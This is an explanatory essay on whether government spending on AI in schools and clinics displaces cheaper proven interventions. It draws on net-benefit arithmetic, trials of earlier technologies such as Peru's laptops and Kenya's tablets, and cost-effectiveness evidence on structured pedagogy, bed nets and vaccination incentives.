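# AI in public services and the cheaper interventions it may displace

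## What does it mean for AI spending to crowd out a cheaper intervention?

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) for schools, clinics, welfare offices and their own departments, and they pay for it from budgets that also cover teachers, nurses and medicines. Every such purchase has an *opportunity cost*, the benefit lost because the resources did not go to their best other use. *Crowding out*, or displacement, is a narrower idea: an AI system crowds out another service when it takes money, staff time or attention that would otherwise have gone to that service. (Macroeconomists use the same phrase for public borrowing that reduces private investment, which is a separate subject.)

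Public bodies buy two broad kinds of AI. Predictive AI estimates something about a person, place or image, such as the chance that an X-ray shows tuberculosis. Generative AI produces text, speech or images, and powers chatbots and newer tutoring programs. Chatbots get most of the publicity, but the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* found that governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI.

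Suppose an education ministry has $500,000 that it has not yet committed. It could buy an AI tutor, a program that explains maths problems to pupils on a tablet and answers their questions. Or it could hire experienced teachers as coaches to sit in on lessons and help colleagues teach better. If it buys the tutor and test scores go up, the purchase is a success in one sense, but the pupils might have gained more from coaching. Nobody will observe what the coaches would have achieved, because the ministry never hired them.

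Economists use *counterfactual* to mean what would have happened without the AI system, including whatever the money would have bought. Because no one can observe this, an analyst picks a specific alternative, the *comparator*, to stand in for it, and that choice can determine the conclusion. The World Bank advises evaluators to compare an AI system with the "best available human or technical alternative". In its example, the value for money of tuberculosis screening software depends on whether the alternative is a symptom check at a lung health camp or a human reading X-rays in a public clinic.

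The World Bank blog post *Supporting cost-effective AI adoption in education* recommends weighing the cost of AI against the high cost of the status quo, a comparison more favorable to AI. About 70 percent of the world's 10-year-olds cannot read and understand a short text, and by 2030 Sub-Saharan Africa would need an extra $6.4 billion a year for primary teachers and $38.7 billion for secondary teachers to meet the UN's education goal. Those sums are the cost of hiring many more teachers. An AI tutor looks cheap beside them, but it could easily be better value than hiring and still worse value than coaching the teachers already in the classroom. Another option for the ministry, also suggested in the post, is AI tools that help teachers plan lessons, which need fewer devices and are often better value than tools for pupils.

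One mistake is to forget what else the money could pay for. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, asked 957 people, some of them international experts on setting priorities in health care, to act as policy makers and decide whether to fund a public health programme. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund it when reminded that the money could pay for other health programmes. The reminder contained no new information, so it should not have affected anyone already thinking about opportunity cost.

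The other mistake is to treat the existence of an alternative as proof of harm. Everything has an opportunity cost, including coaching. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, correctly argues that the opportunity cost of AI investment does not show that AI crowds out more valuable projects, but does oblige public authorities to compare the two.

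### Money, staff time and attention

Money is the easiest of the three resources to count, though buyers often count it badly. The World Bank describes AI as an operating cost, not a one-off purchase, because someone has to keep monitoring, updating and paying for the system after launch. The ministry will therefore also need money for its $500,000 AI tutor in next year's budget.

Skilled staff time should be counted separately from money, because a free tool can still use a great deal of it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm scores 100 people and flags those who seem to need a service most. A flag raises a person's probability of requesting the service from 0.1 to 0.6. If the algorithm flags the top 40, staff can expect 30 requests, 24 from flagged people and 6 from the rest. A team with room for 40 would have unfilled places and should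 flag more people, while a team with room for 10 would have to turn 20 people away. If the smaller team fills its places at random, some low scorers will take places from high scorers.

Without the flags, the small team would have had ten requests for its ten places. The flags improve who gets served, with an average of eight places going to the top 40, up from four. But they also create a queue, and managing it takes hours away from the service.

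AI projects also take up officials' attention. Someone in the ministry has to judge the vendor's claims, check the system's output and notice when it gets worse, and in a small ministry that person may also run the coaching programme. Mobile health, the delivery of health services by phone, offers a precedent. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reports that scattered and duplicate pilots became such a problem in Uganda that the government put a moratorium on them in 2012. This suggests that pilots can compete for officials' attention, but it does not measure what they displaced. Budgets do not record attention, so this part of the crowding-out argument is the hardest to test.

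### Units of benefit, and what a trial can show

A comparison needs a common unit and evidence that the programme caused the gain. A *randomised trial* provides that evidence. Researchers assign people, schools or clinics by chance to receive a programme or not, so they can credit later differences to the programme rather than to the kind of people who signed up for it.

Education trials usually report gains in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. Fab AI, working with Google DeepMind and with support from Sierra Leone's education ministry, ran an eight-week classroom trial of AI-guided learning with more than 1,700 junior-secondary maths pupils. The Center for Global Development reports a gain of 0.26 SD, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. It also says it is unclear whether the programme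 was cheap to run, so a finance official could not tell from this result whether to buy the tool.

What a trial can show also depends on what the control group gets. A trial that compares AI with ordinary lessons gives no information about coaching. If pupils in the control group use a free chatbot at home, as more will when AI spreads, the trial measures only how much better the official tool is than the chatbot.

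Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) are also hard to compare across places, because the same improvement in learning is fewer SD where pupils' scores vary more. *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently* (Angrist, Evans and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the *learning-adjusted year of schooling* (LAYS), which weights each year at school by how much pupils learn in it. South Africa's 10 years of schooling count as about 5 LAYS because its test scores are about half of Singapore's, while Singapore's 14 years count as 13.

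Using this unit, they compared more than 200 programmes and policies across 52 countries. Two approaches, structured pedagogy and targeted instruction, averaged around 3 LAYS per $100. Structured pedagogy gives teachers lesson plans, matching materials and regular coaching as one package. Targeted instruction groups pupils by what they can do instead of by age. Extra school inputs alone did poorly.

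Health economists measure a programme's benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) gained or *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs) averted. A QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. A DALY is a healthy year lost. A person's DALYs are the years lost by dying early plus the years lived with an illness multiplied by a severity weight, from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). Someone who lives four years with a condition weighted 0.25 and then dies ten years early accounts for 1 + 10 = 11 DALYs.

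No single unit measures all of an intervention's benefits. Angrist and colleagues found cash transfers poor value for producing learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS), but acknowledged that cash is very good at reducing poverty, its main purpose. A narrow unit could also understate the value of an AI tutor, or overstate it.

### The arithmetic of net benefit

Once there is a unit, one short formula does most of the work:

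net benefit = ΔE − ΔC/k

ΔE is the extra benefit that the AI system produces over its comparator, in whatever unit the analyst has chosen, and ΔC is its extra cost. The *displacement price*, k, is what it costs the existing service to produce one unit of benefit with the last dollars it receives. Dividing ΔC by k converts the AI system's extra cost into units of benefit lost elsewhere. It is difficult to estimate k for a real health system, but Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the ... cost-effectiveness threshold*, estimated it at £12,936 per QALY for England's National Health Service.

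In this example with invented numbers, the ministry's AI tutor costs $500,000 and yields 400 units of benefit. The service that loses the money had been producing one unit for every $1,000, so it now produces 500 fewer. The net result is a loss of 100 units. A trial comparing the tutor with nothing would correctly measure a gain of 400 units, even though buying the tutor left pupils as a whole worse off.

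If the existing service instead needs $2,000 to produce a unit, the diverted money would have produced only 250 units there, and the same tutor yields a net gain of 150. The net result changes sign at k = $1,250, the tutor's own cost per unit. A low k means that the existing service produces units cheaply, so the tutor is less likely to produce a net gain.

*Guiding Health Resource Allocation* (Rao, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives a country-scale example, a hypothetical treatment that costs $600 per patient, averts 2 DALYs for each, and goes to 200,000 people. It averts 400,000 DALYs for $120 million. In a health system where averting a DALY elsewhere costs $500 (k = $500), the same money would have averted 240,000 DALYs, so the country gains 160,000 and should fund the treatment. Where k is $200, the money would have averted 600,000 DALYs, so the country loses 200,000 and should not fund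 it.

A positive result means only that the tutor produces more than the spending it displaces, not that it was the best purchase available. If k is still $2,000 and coaching could produce a unit for $500, spending the ministry's $500,000 on coaches would yield 1,000 units, a net gain of 750 compared with the tutor's 150.

The second complication is that dollars do not capture every scarce resource. Suppose the tutor also takes up 2,000 hours of teachers' time that no budget pays for, and teachers would otherwise have produced a unit of benefit every 20 hours. That is another 100 units lost, and the gain of 150 shrinks to 50. (An analyst who has already counted those hours in ΔC should not count them again.)

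### Four premises to test

AI is crowding out a cheaper and better intervention only if four claims are all true. Someone who thinks each claim is 80 percent likely, and independent of the others, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 percent.

1. The AI system does less per dollar than the alternative. This takes a cost as well as an effect, and the Sierra Leone result comes with only the effect. The answer can also go out of date: the Center for Global Development calculates that planned AI trials last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. Nor are the two options always rivals. Another piece from the Center for Global Development recommends using some AI money to strengthen solutions that already work, which in the ministry's case might mean a tool for the coaches.

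2. The alternative really works. Low-tech is not the same as effective, as the poor showing of school inputs makes clear. Angrist and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences in cost-effectiveness, because the data on both costs and impacts are imprecise. An advantage of ten to one for coaching would mean something. An advantage of 20 percent might be noise.

3. The money really would have gone there. Often it would not. Critics writing for the Center for Global Development complain that donors' earmarks tie money to a disease or an intervention and not to the most health per dollar. If a donor will pay for AI and nothing else, the tutor takes no money from coaching, though it may still take teachers' time. The opposite error is to assume that nothing was lost because nobody cancelled anything. Lomas, Ochalek and Faria, in *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness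 analysis for health technology assessment*, point out that health services rarely respond to a new cost by closing a whole service. They ration through "deterrence, delay, dilution, deflection and denial", and a slightly longer wait in many clinics is hard to trace to one purchase.

4. The alternative could be expanded. A coaching programme may do very well with its first fifty coaches and much less well with its next five hundred, if good coaches are scarce. Angrist and colleagues note that many interventions are less effective at scale, and Lomas and colleagues that poorer countries can run short of health workers and infrastructure as well as funds. This is where the case for AI is strongest, since a ministry can copy software far more easily than it can find another good coach. Tablets, electricity and teachers' time are harder to copy, and the tutor needs those too.

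## What happened when earlier technologies were bought for schools, clinics and villages?

Long before AI, governments and donors bought laptops, tablets, water pumps, cooking stoves and fingerprint readers for poor schools and villages. Researchers ran randomised trials of several of these programmes, in one case for ten years. Some of the purchases achieved almost nothing and some were excellent value.

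### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child began in 2005 at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its founders wanted every child in poor regions to own a cheap, sturdy laptop, the XO. They advertised a price of $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru bought 902,000, more than any other country, which comes to roughly $180 million before training and repairs. At the time, Peru spent about $438 a year on each primary pupil and low-income countries spent about $48, so a laptop cost as much as nearly half a year's schooling in Peru and about four years' schooling in low-income countries.

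Peru's One Laptop per Child programme chose rural schools by lottery, so researchers could measure its effect. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 209 schools that received laptops with 110 that did not. After about 15 months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the others. The average gain in maths and language was 0.003 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a gain larger than 0.11.

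Records stored on the laptops help to explain this. Pupils mostly opened the word processor, the browser, games and music programs. Nothing on the laptops taught the maths or language curriculum directly, and teachers had no clear instructions about which activity to use for which lesson. Pupils also did not read more, even though each laptop carried about 200 e-books and only about a quarter of families in these communities had more than five books at home.

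Peruvian pupils with laptops scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher on tests of general cognitive skills, such as completing a visual pattern, or around five months of normal progress. But the published version of the study, *Technology and child development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), described that evidence as inconclusive, and a later survey of other schools in Peru found no such gain.

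Fifteen months may have been too short for the laptops to show benefits, because teachers need time to learn how to use a new tool. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten years of records from 531 other schools in the same original lottery, 296 with laptops and 235 without. It could not reuse the first sample because the government gave laptops to the comparison schools after the 15-month study. Test scores showed no clear pattern of improvement over time, and pupils were no more likely to finish primary school, finish secondary school or enrol in a university. The data ruled out average gains above 0.05 SD in second-grade maths and 0.03 SD in reading.

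Some laptops reached the control schools from 2011, and those schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil by 2019, so the comparison is imperfect. But the findings hold for older cohorts and earlier years, when the gap in access was wider.

The published study makes a weaker claim of harm than the earlier working paper. The abstract of the working paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), reported that pupils in the laptop program were 2.2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time and 3.1 points less likely to finish secondary school on time. But testing many outcomes will produce a few "significant" results by chance, and after the usual correction for this neither drop was significant, as the working paper noted further on. The published study's 2025 abstract reports no significant effect on completion. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child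 Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the fall in on-time primary completion, now 2.1 points, as too imprecise to rule out no effect.

*Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025), a brief written from the working paper, still lists the earlier claim of drops among its main results. It is safer to say that the laptops did not help than that they held children back.

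Limited use and narrow gains in skills may help explain why ten years made so little difference. Teachers in laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely than other teachers to report training on the machines, but their digital skills did not improve, and they used computers in lessons only slightly more. Pupils could take the laptops home, but only about a fifth did, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the researchers' article about the study. Pupils got much better at using the XO itself, by 0.40 SD, but little or no better at using ordinary computers and no better at using the internet.

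In the formula for net benefit, ΔE was about zero in Peru and ΔC was about $200 per pupil. If test scores and years of schooling are the right measure of benefit, the purchase was a loss whatever the displacement price. Cristia and colleagues warned that such spending is especially costly in countries where teachers earn little, since the same money would pay for a lot of training or many extra teachers. They did not test those alternatives, so the trial does not show how much learning Peru gave up.

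A study of internet connections in Peruvian schools, which Cueto and colleagues cite, found gains of 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. Schools did not get these connections by lottery, so the evidence is weaker than that from the laptop trials, but it suggests that the benefits of some school technology take years to appear.

### Separating the device from the programme around it

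The Peruvian trials compared laptops with no laptops. A ministry that already has a good programme needs to compare that programme with and without the technology.

Kenya's Primary Math and Reading Initiative (PRIMR) was a structured pedagogy package of textbooks, lesson guides, training and coaching. In 2013 RTI International, the American research institute that ran PRIMR, tried three ways of adding devices to it in Kisumu county, using four groups of 20 schools. One group got PRIMR plus tablets for the coaches, another got PRIMR plus tablets for the teachers, and a third got PRIMR plus e-readers for the pupils. The fourth group carried on as usual, without PRIMR.

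The reading gains come from *Tangerine®:Class for data-informed instructional decision making in Kenya* (Lang'o, Kwayumba and Koko), and the cost per child comes from *Cost-Effectiveness and EdTech* (Chuang, Burnett and Robinson, 2021). The last column is one divided by the other.

| Who got the device | Total cost per pupil | Gain over ordinary schools | Cost of each 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches (tablets) | $4.66 | 0.44 SD | $1.06 |
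| Teachers (tablets) | $7.56 | 0.47 SD | $1.61 |
| Pupils (e-readers) | $44.56 | 0.35 SD | $12.73 |

All three versions did better than the ordinary schools, but that doesn't show the technology worked, because all three groups also got textbooks, lesson guides and coaching, which cost $4.56 per pupil. The coaches' tablets added ten cents, so the coach group is a fair stand-in for PRIMR without technology. Compared with the coach group, the teacher-tablet group cost $2.90 more per pupil and gained an extra 0.03 SD. The e-reader group cost $39.90 more and had a smaller gain. Kenya could have put nine pupils through the coach version for the price of one with an e-reader. Benjamin Piper and colleagues, who published the trial in *Does technology improve reading outcomes?* (2016), concluded that the devices did not improve reading significantly more than the programme did without them.

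The effect sizes are less reliable than the costs. The researchers assigned whole school zones to groups, with only two zones per group, so one unusually well-run zone could shift a result. The difference between 0.44 and 0.47 is not meaningful, and even the e-readers' true effect may not be lower, despite their 0.35. RTI International was also evaluating its own programme. A tenfold difference in cost is much harder to dismiss. RTI's *Kenya Primary Math and Reading (PRIMR) Initiative* rates the coach tablets nearly twice as cost-effective as the next best option, a wider gap than the table shows, and the e-readers far less cost-effective than the status quo.

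Kenya acted on the result. Google donated tablets, and the government planned to give one to each of its 1,056 coaches. This was a good use of technology. Coaches recorded their lesson observations on the tablets, and the location data let officials check that a coach had visited the school.

The effect of educational software is also hard to measure, because the software usually comes with extra time to practise, and pupils can learn from the time alone. In *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech*, Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (2020) separated the two effects in an experiment with more than 4,000 schoolchildren in rural China. One group got extra sessions with software, another got a paper workbook for the same extra time, and a control group got neither. Comparing the software group with the control group measures the combined effect of the software and the extra time, while comparing it with the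 workbook group measures what the computer adds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pupils using software finish 0.10 SD ahead of the control group and pupils using workbooks finish 0.08 SD ahead. The software itself then adds 0.02 SD, but without the workbook group, researchers would attribute the full 0.10 SD to it. In the real experiment, the whole package raised results, but the computer's own contribution was generally small or nil.

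The trial is strong evidence about computerised practice but much weaker evidence about more sophisticated educational software. As Chuang and colleagues point out, the Chinese program did not adjust to each child's level, which is the feature that most plausibly makes a computer better than a workbook. The trial's method is useful for testing both kinds of software.

### Pumps, stoves and absent nurses

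The PlayPump was a children's roundabout that drew water from a borehole into a tank as it turned. It cost about $14,000, around four times as much as a hand pump, and its backers planned to serve 10 million people in Africa with 4,000 of them, or 2,500 people per pump. At a basic 15 litres each, those people would need 37,500 litres a day. The pump lifted about 1,400 litres an hour under good conditions, so children would have had to play on it for about 27 hours a day, as *The Guardian* pointed out in 2009. When the children were at school or tired, women had to push the roundabout. These figures were enough to show that hand pumps were the better buy, without a randomised trial.

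Improved cooking stoves passed the test that the PlayPump failed. In the laboratory they burned less fuel and gave off less smoke than traditional stoves, and smoke from indoor cooking is a serious cause of lung disease. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) used a lottery to allocate a widely used model to households in Orissa, a poor state in eastern India, and followed them for up to four years. People inhaled less smoke in the first year, but that benefit then disappeared, and the study found no improvement in lung function and no saving in fuel. Households used the stoves irregularly, didn't maintain them and used them less over time. A trial that stopped at twelve months would have found a reduction in smoke, and a government could easily have bought millions of stoves because of that result.

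Government nurses in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan in western India, often did not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a scheme in which a local charity recorded the nurses' attendance and the health administration promised to punish the worst absentees. Attendance rose sharply at first. Then the administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and eighteen months after the start the scheme had no effect. Only the nurses' superiors could act on the attendance records, and they had lost interest.

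### Purchases that worked

Mindspark is Indian software that works out what a pupil can already do and chooses exercises at that level. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian tested it in Delhi, using a lottery to offer free places at after-school centres. After about four and a half months, pupils who won a place were ahead of those who didn't by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi, which are very large gains for so short a programme. Chuang and colleagues add that the gains did not depend on a pupil's sex, family income or starting score.

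Many of the pupils in the Mindspark trial in Delhi were years behind the curriculum, so a teacher who followed the textbook was teaching over their heads, while the software started from each pupil's own level. But the pupils also got 90 extra minutes a day, half with the software and half in a small group with a teaching assistant. The trial measured the effect of the whole package, and the Chinese experiment is a reason to ask how much of the gain came from the extra time and the assistant rather than from adapting to each pupil. The two trials differ in too many other ways to settle this. The answer matters mainly to a ministry that wants to buy the software without the extra teaching.

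The other clear success is a payment system. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh issued cards linked to fingerprints, so that pensioners and workers on a public employment scheme could prove who they were and collect their money. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *Building State Capacity* (2016), randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, got the cards. Although the system was only partly in place when they measured it, wages came faster and more predictably, and officials stole less of the money. The time workers saved in collecting their wages was worth as much as the whole cost of the system, before counting the reduction in theft. Recipients overwhelmingly preferred the cards to the old system.

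### What separated the good purchases from the bad ones

The type of technology explains very little about the results. The laptops and Mindspark both put children in front of a screen, and the attendance records and payment cards both made it harder for public employees to cheat, yet results differed within each pair. Comparing these pairs is more informative than comparing high-tech programs with low-tech ones.

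In Peru, the laptops solved a shortage of computers, but that shortage was not what kept pupils from learning maths. Mindspark addressed something that plainly did, the mismatch between the lessons and the pupils' level. Economists call such an obstacle a binding constraint, because removing other obstacles does little good while it remains.

Hindsight can mislead here. If the laptops had worked, it would have been easy to explain that children with fewer than five books at home had been held back by a lack of reading material, and that 200 e-books had fixed it. The advice to "find the binding constraint" is useful only if buyers can find it before paying, which they sometimes can. Anyone who turned on an XO in 2009 could have noticed that it had no maths lessons, and a simple calculation would have been enough to reject the PlayPump.

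The monitoring scheme in Udaipur threatened nurses who wanted to keep their absences, and the one in Andhra Pradesh threatened some officials who wanted to keep taking a cut of the wages. In Udaipur only the nurses' own superiors could enforce the rules, and they could quietly grant exemptions. In Andhra Pradesh the card was part of the payment itself, so recipients used it each time they collected their money, and millions of them had a reason to want it to continue. For any system meant to control staff, it therefore seems useful to ask who can switch it off and whether they would want to.

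Sustained use matters for a similar reason. A stove improves a family's health only if they cook on it correctly every day and repair it. They notice the inconvenience but can't see the health gain. The Kenyan coaches, by contrast, used their tablets for school visits that were already part of their job.

These cases are few, and several became famous because they were spectacular, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of technology purchases fail. They are more useful for seeing how purchases fail and how an evaluation can miss it. Finding the problem with the stoves took a trial longer than a year. For Kenya's devices, it took a comparison with the same programme without them, and for China's software, a comparison with a workbook.

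### How well the comparison with AI holds up

Advice to governments already compares AI with earlier technologies. The *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) from J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, cites laptops and cookstoves as promising technologies that failed because their backers overlooked context, delivery and incentives. It warns that AI programmes face missing devices and connections, low trust, weak digital skills and weak state capacity. It also recommends trials that compare AI with non-AI alternatives.

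Those warnings are sensible, but AI differs from a laptop in at least three ways that could change the verdict.

Peru had to pay for every additional laptop. Giving an existing AI program to another pupil costs very little, though usage fees and support still cost something. The savings could be large. In Kenya, devices cost $40 per pupil when each pupil had one, $3 when the teacher had one and ten cents when the coach had one. Software that runs on a device someone already has could cost even less.

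If every device in these trials had been free, the teacher tablets in Kenya would have been worthwhile, because even 0.03 SD is worth having at no cost, if the gain is real. The Peruvian laptops would still have produced no measurable learning. Low cost can't justify a technology with no benefit, so the laptops' failure to improve learning is a stronger reason to doubt AI tutors than the laptops' price.

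**Phones.** Families often already own a phone, which removes the largest cost in the Peruvian programme and some of the difficulty of getting people to adopt an unfamiliar device. Botswana tried this without AI when schools closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Families received weekly maths problems by text message, and some also got calls from an instructor who talked parent and child through the problems. Chuang and colleagues cite early results of 0.16 to 0.29 SD. The published study found a gain of 0.12 SD from texts and calls together, which is still very good for the money, and little benefit from texts alone. So using phones made the programme cheap, but the children seem to have learned mainly from talking with the instructor. Whether an AI voice could do the instructor's job is an open question.

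Phone programmes also do nothing for households that have no phone, or only one that a parent takes to work. Peru at least gave every child in the chosen schools a laptop.

An XO laptop bought in 2009 was still the same machine in 2014, and by then the number of laptops per pupil in the programme schools had started to fall as machines broke or went missing. An AI system can improve after a school has bought it, when the supplier replaces the underlying model, so a ten-year follow-up of an AI tutor bought today would describe a product that no longer existed.

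Of the old failures, the laptops are the one that better software would most likely have prevented. They lacked lessons tied to the curriculum, exercises at the pupil's level and guidance for the teacher, and a good AI tutor could provide all of these. Cueto and colleagues themselves suggest that AI might support more personalised and effective teaching, although they would still want to know how it fits into ordinary lessons. The Delhi result is evidence that computers can teach, so a ministry would be wrong to read the Peruvian result as proof that they cannot.

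Software would have done much less for the stoves and the nurses. A smarter stove still needs a family that wants to cook on it and someone to repair it. An AI system could have flagged every suspicious exemption in the Udaipur nurses' attendance records, but its reports would have gone to the same administrators who were granting the exemptions.

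## Which cheaper interventions are known to work, and how securely?

An official who objects that an AI system crowds out a better intervention should be able to name that intervention. In education the names usually come from the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel, a group of thirteen researchers and education officials who advise poorer countries on school spending. The World Bank, UNICEF and the British and American governments convened the panel in 2020.

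### How the panel sorts programmes

*Cost-Effective Approaches to Improve Global Learning* (2023) is still the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel's current ranking, and it has five tiers. The panel's *Resources* page, last changed in July 2026, lists no later edition, only a 2025 report on teaching children to read.

| Tier | Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Great buys | Strong, and very good value | Structured pedagogy, targeted instruction, information for families |
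| Good buys | Good, and good value | Preschool, merit scholarships, deworming where worms are common |
| Promising | Some strong trials, little on cost or scale | Adaptive software on computers schools already have, phone tutoring, community-hired teaching staff |
| Effective but expensive | Good, but the gains cost a lot | Cash transfers, school meals |
| Bad buys | Repeated failure or poor value | Laptops and tablets alone; textbooks, smaller classes or higher salaries alone |

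The panel counted randomised trials and studies that find a fair comparison group without randomising. In its newest search, a trial had to randomise at least 20 units, such as schools, so the Kenyan tablet trial, with eight school zones, would not have qualified. The panel gave extra weight to programmes that had worked in hundreds of schools or across a whole system. Only 120 of its 550 studies had cost data, so it partly inferred other programmes' costs from similar ones. It used judgement to decide the final placing, rather than counting positive results.

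The panel was not disinterested, because some of its members had helped develop the interventions it assessed. Rukmini Banerji runs Pratham, the Indian charity that developed the best-known form of targeted instruction, and Benjamin Piper published the Kenyan PRIMR trials. Noam Angrist, whose cost-effectiveness figures the panel used, is affiliated with Youth Impact, a charity that runs targeted instruction and phone tutoring. However, anyone can inspect the underlying trials, and in a small field the experts have often helped develop the interventions themselves.

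The panel calls buying hardware alone "almost always a bad use of funds", but the same bottom tier includes several alternatives that a critic of AI might prefer, such as extra teachers to shrink classes. If a ministry would otherwise have spent the money on those, an AI tutor would not have to achieve much to be the better purchase.

### What the two classroom programmes consist of

In a structured pedagogy lesson, the teacher demonstrates a skill, the class practises it with the teacher, and then pupils try it alone. Teachers train by rehearsing these lessons instead of hearing about theories of learning. A coach later watches a real lesson and gives feedback. The lesson plans don't have to be word-for-word scripts, and teachers with little training can use them.

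The panel attributes the results to these parts reinforcing each other, so the results may not carry over to a ministry that buys only the books. It also warns that teachers may resist and that the package needs to match the official curriculum and exams.

In targeted instruction, a teacher gives each child a short oral test of reading and arithmetic, then groups children by the result. In Pratham's version, called Teaching at the Right Level, the groups usually mix pupils from grades three to five. For part of each day, the teacher sets the official syllabus aside and teaches each group at its level, using story cards and letter charts. The teacher repeats the test to see who should move up. The trainers have taught this way themselves, and ideally they return to help in class.

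This suits a school where many pupils are far behind the syllabus and at very different levels. It would do much less for a class that is keeping up.

Giving families information is the cheapest of these interventions. A school or ministry tells parents and pupils what educated people earn locally, what funding exists, or how good nearby schools are. This can only work if it corrects a mistaken belief and the family can act on the information. Telling a girl's parents that secondary school would raise her earnings doesn't help if there is no secondary school nearby.

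### What a hundred dollars buys

Angrist and colleagues turn test scores into learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS) with a short formula:

LAYS = (β ÷ 0.8) × t

Here β is the gain per year in SD, t is the length of the study in years, and 0.8 SD is roughly what pupils in a very strong school system learn in a year. A programme that raises scores by 0.25 SD in one year therefore yields 0.31 LAYS.

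Their appendix gives the gain and the LAYS per $100 for each programme. Dividing one by the other gives the cost per child.

| Programme | LAYS per child | Cost per child | LAYS per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on earnings, Madagascar | 0.25 | $0.18 | 141 |
| Sorting pupils by level, Kenya | 0.20 | $0.48 | 41 |
| Structured curriculum and teacher training, Argentina | 0.69 | $4.45 | 15 |
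| Same, plus coaching, Argentina | 0.81 | $14.20 | 5.7 |
| PRIMR (structured pedagogy), Kenya | 0.38 | $4.57 | 8.2 |
| Tusome (structured pedagogy), Kenya | 1.04 | $21 | 4.9 |
| Remedial teaching, India | 0.17 | $4.48 | 3.8 |
| Structured pedagogy training, Papua New Guinea | 0.53 | $57 | 0.93 |
| Government-led targeted instruction, India | 0.19 | $22 | 0.86 |

Cost-effectiveness varies enormously within each approach. Targeted instruction ranges from about 0.3 learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS) per $100 in one Ghanaian version to 41 in Kenya. Angrist and colleagues list structured pedagogy and targeted instruction among the approaches with fairly low variation, but that variation is low only by the standards of this field.

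Some of the spread comes from what the analyst counts as a cost. The 48 cents in Kenya pays for sorting pupils into two classes by ability in schools that already have a second teacher. Angrist and colleagues list extra teachers plus sorting separately, at about $12 a pupil and 2.4 LAYS per $100. A ministry with no spare teachers should use those figures.

Argentina's two entries are useful for anyone choosing between coaches and software. Adding coaching to the cheaper package raised the cost by about $9.80 per pupil and the gain by 0.12 learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS). That is about 1.2 LAYS per $100, compared with 15 for the cheaper package alone, although the 0.12 difference is small enough to be partly noise.

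Information for families ranks first among the categories, but this is the least reliable placing because it rests on only two cost estimates. Among the individual programmes, information on earnings yielded 141 LAYS per $100 in Madagascar and 0.05 in the Dominican Republic. Text messages and meetings cost so little that they are still worth trying, but falling short of the Madagascar result is not a good reason to reject another programme.

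The list also includes Kenyan textbooks at 4.5 LAYS per $100, nearly as good as Tusome. That figure covers only the top fifth of pupils, and the panel rates textbooks alone as a bad buy. Over half of the programmes that Angrist and colleagues reviewed had no statistically significant effect, and the ranking of individual programmes leaves those out.

### Cheap health care

Insecticide-treated bed nets have some of the strongest evidence of any health purchase in poor countries. Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler pooled the randomised trials in a 2018 Cochrane review, *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*. Compared with no nets, treated nets cut young children's deaths from all causes by 17 percent, saving about 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

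GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimated around 2024 that its highest-rated charities saved a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. These include a distributor of bed nets and New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums to have their babies vaccinated. If a child who would have died lives another 60 healthy years, $4,500 per life comes to $75 per DALY averted. Discounting future years at 3 percent, as many health economists do, raises the figure to about $160. Both figures are below $200, the lower of the two displacement prices in Rao and colleagues' hypothetical example, so an AI system that takes money from bed nets or vaccination would have to be very cost-effective to make up for the loss.

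These are estimates from a model. Many of the bed net trials are decades old, and mosquitoes have since become more resistant to the insecticide, so GiveWell adjusts the trial results downward.

Small gifts can also make vaccination cheaper. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested this in Udaipur, the Indian district where the nurses' attendance scheme collapsed (*Improving immunisation coverage in rural India*, 2010). In comparison villages, 6 percent of young children were fully immunised. Reliable monthly camps raised that to 18 percent. Adding a kilo of lentils for parents at each visit and a set of metal plates once the course was complete raised it to 39 percent. Even counting the gifts, the cost per fully immunised child fell from $56 to $28, because a nurse's day costs the same however many children come.

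Oral rehydration salts, a mix of sugar and salts for children with diarrhoea, save lives and cost well under a dollar a sachet. No single cost per DALY describes them well, because most of the expense is in getting them to the children who need them. *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?* (Wagner et al., 2024) found that health providers in India often failed to prescribe the salts, mainly because they wrongly believed patients did not want them. The treatment is known to work, but it is much less certain how to get people to use it.

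### What happens when a government takes over

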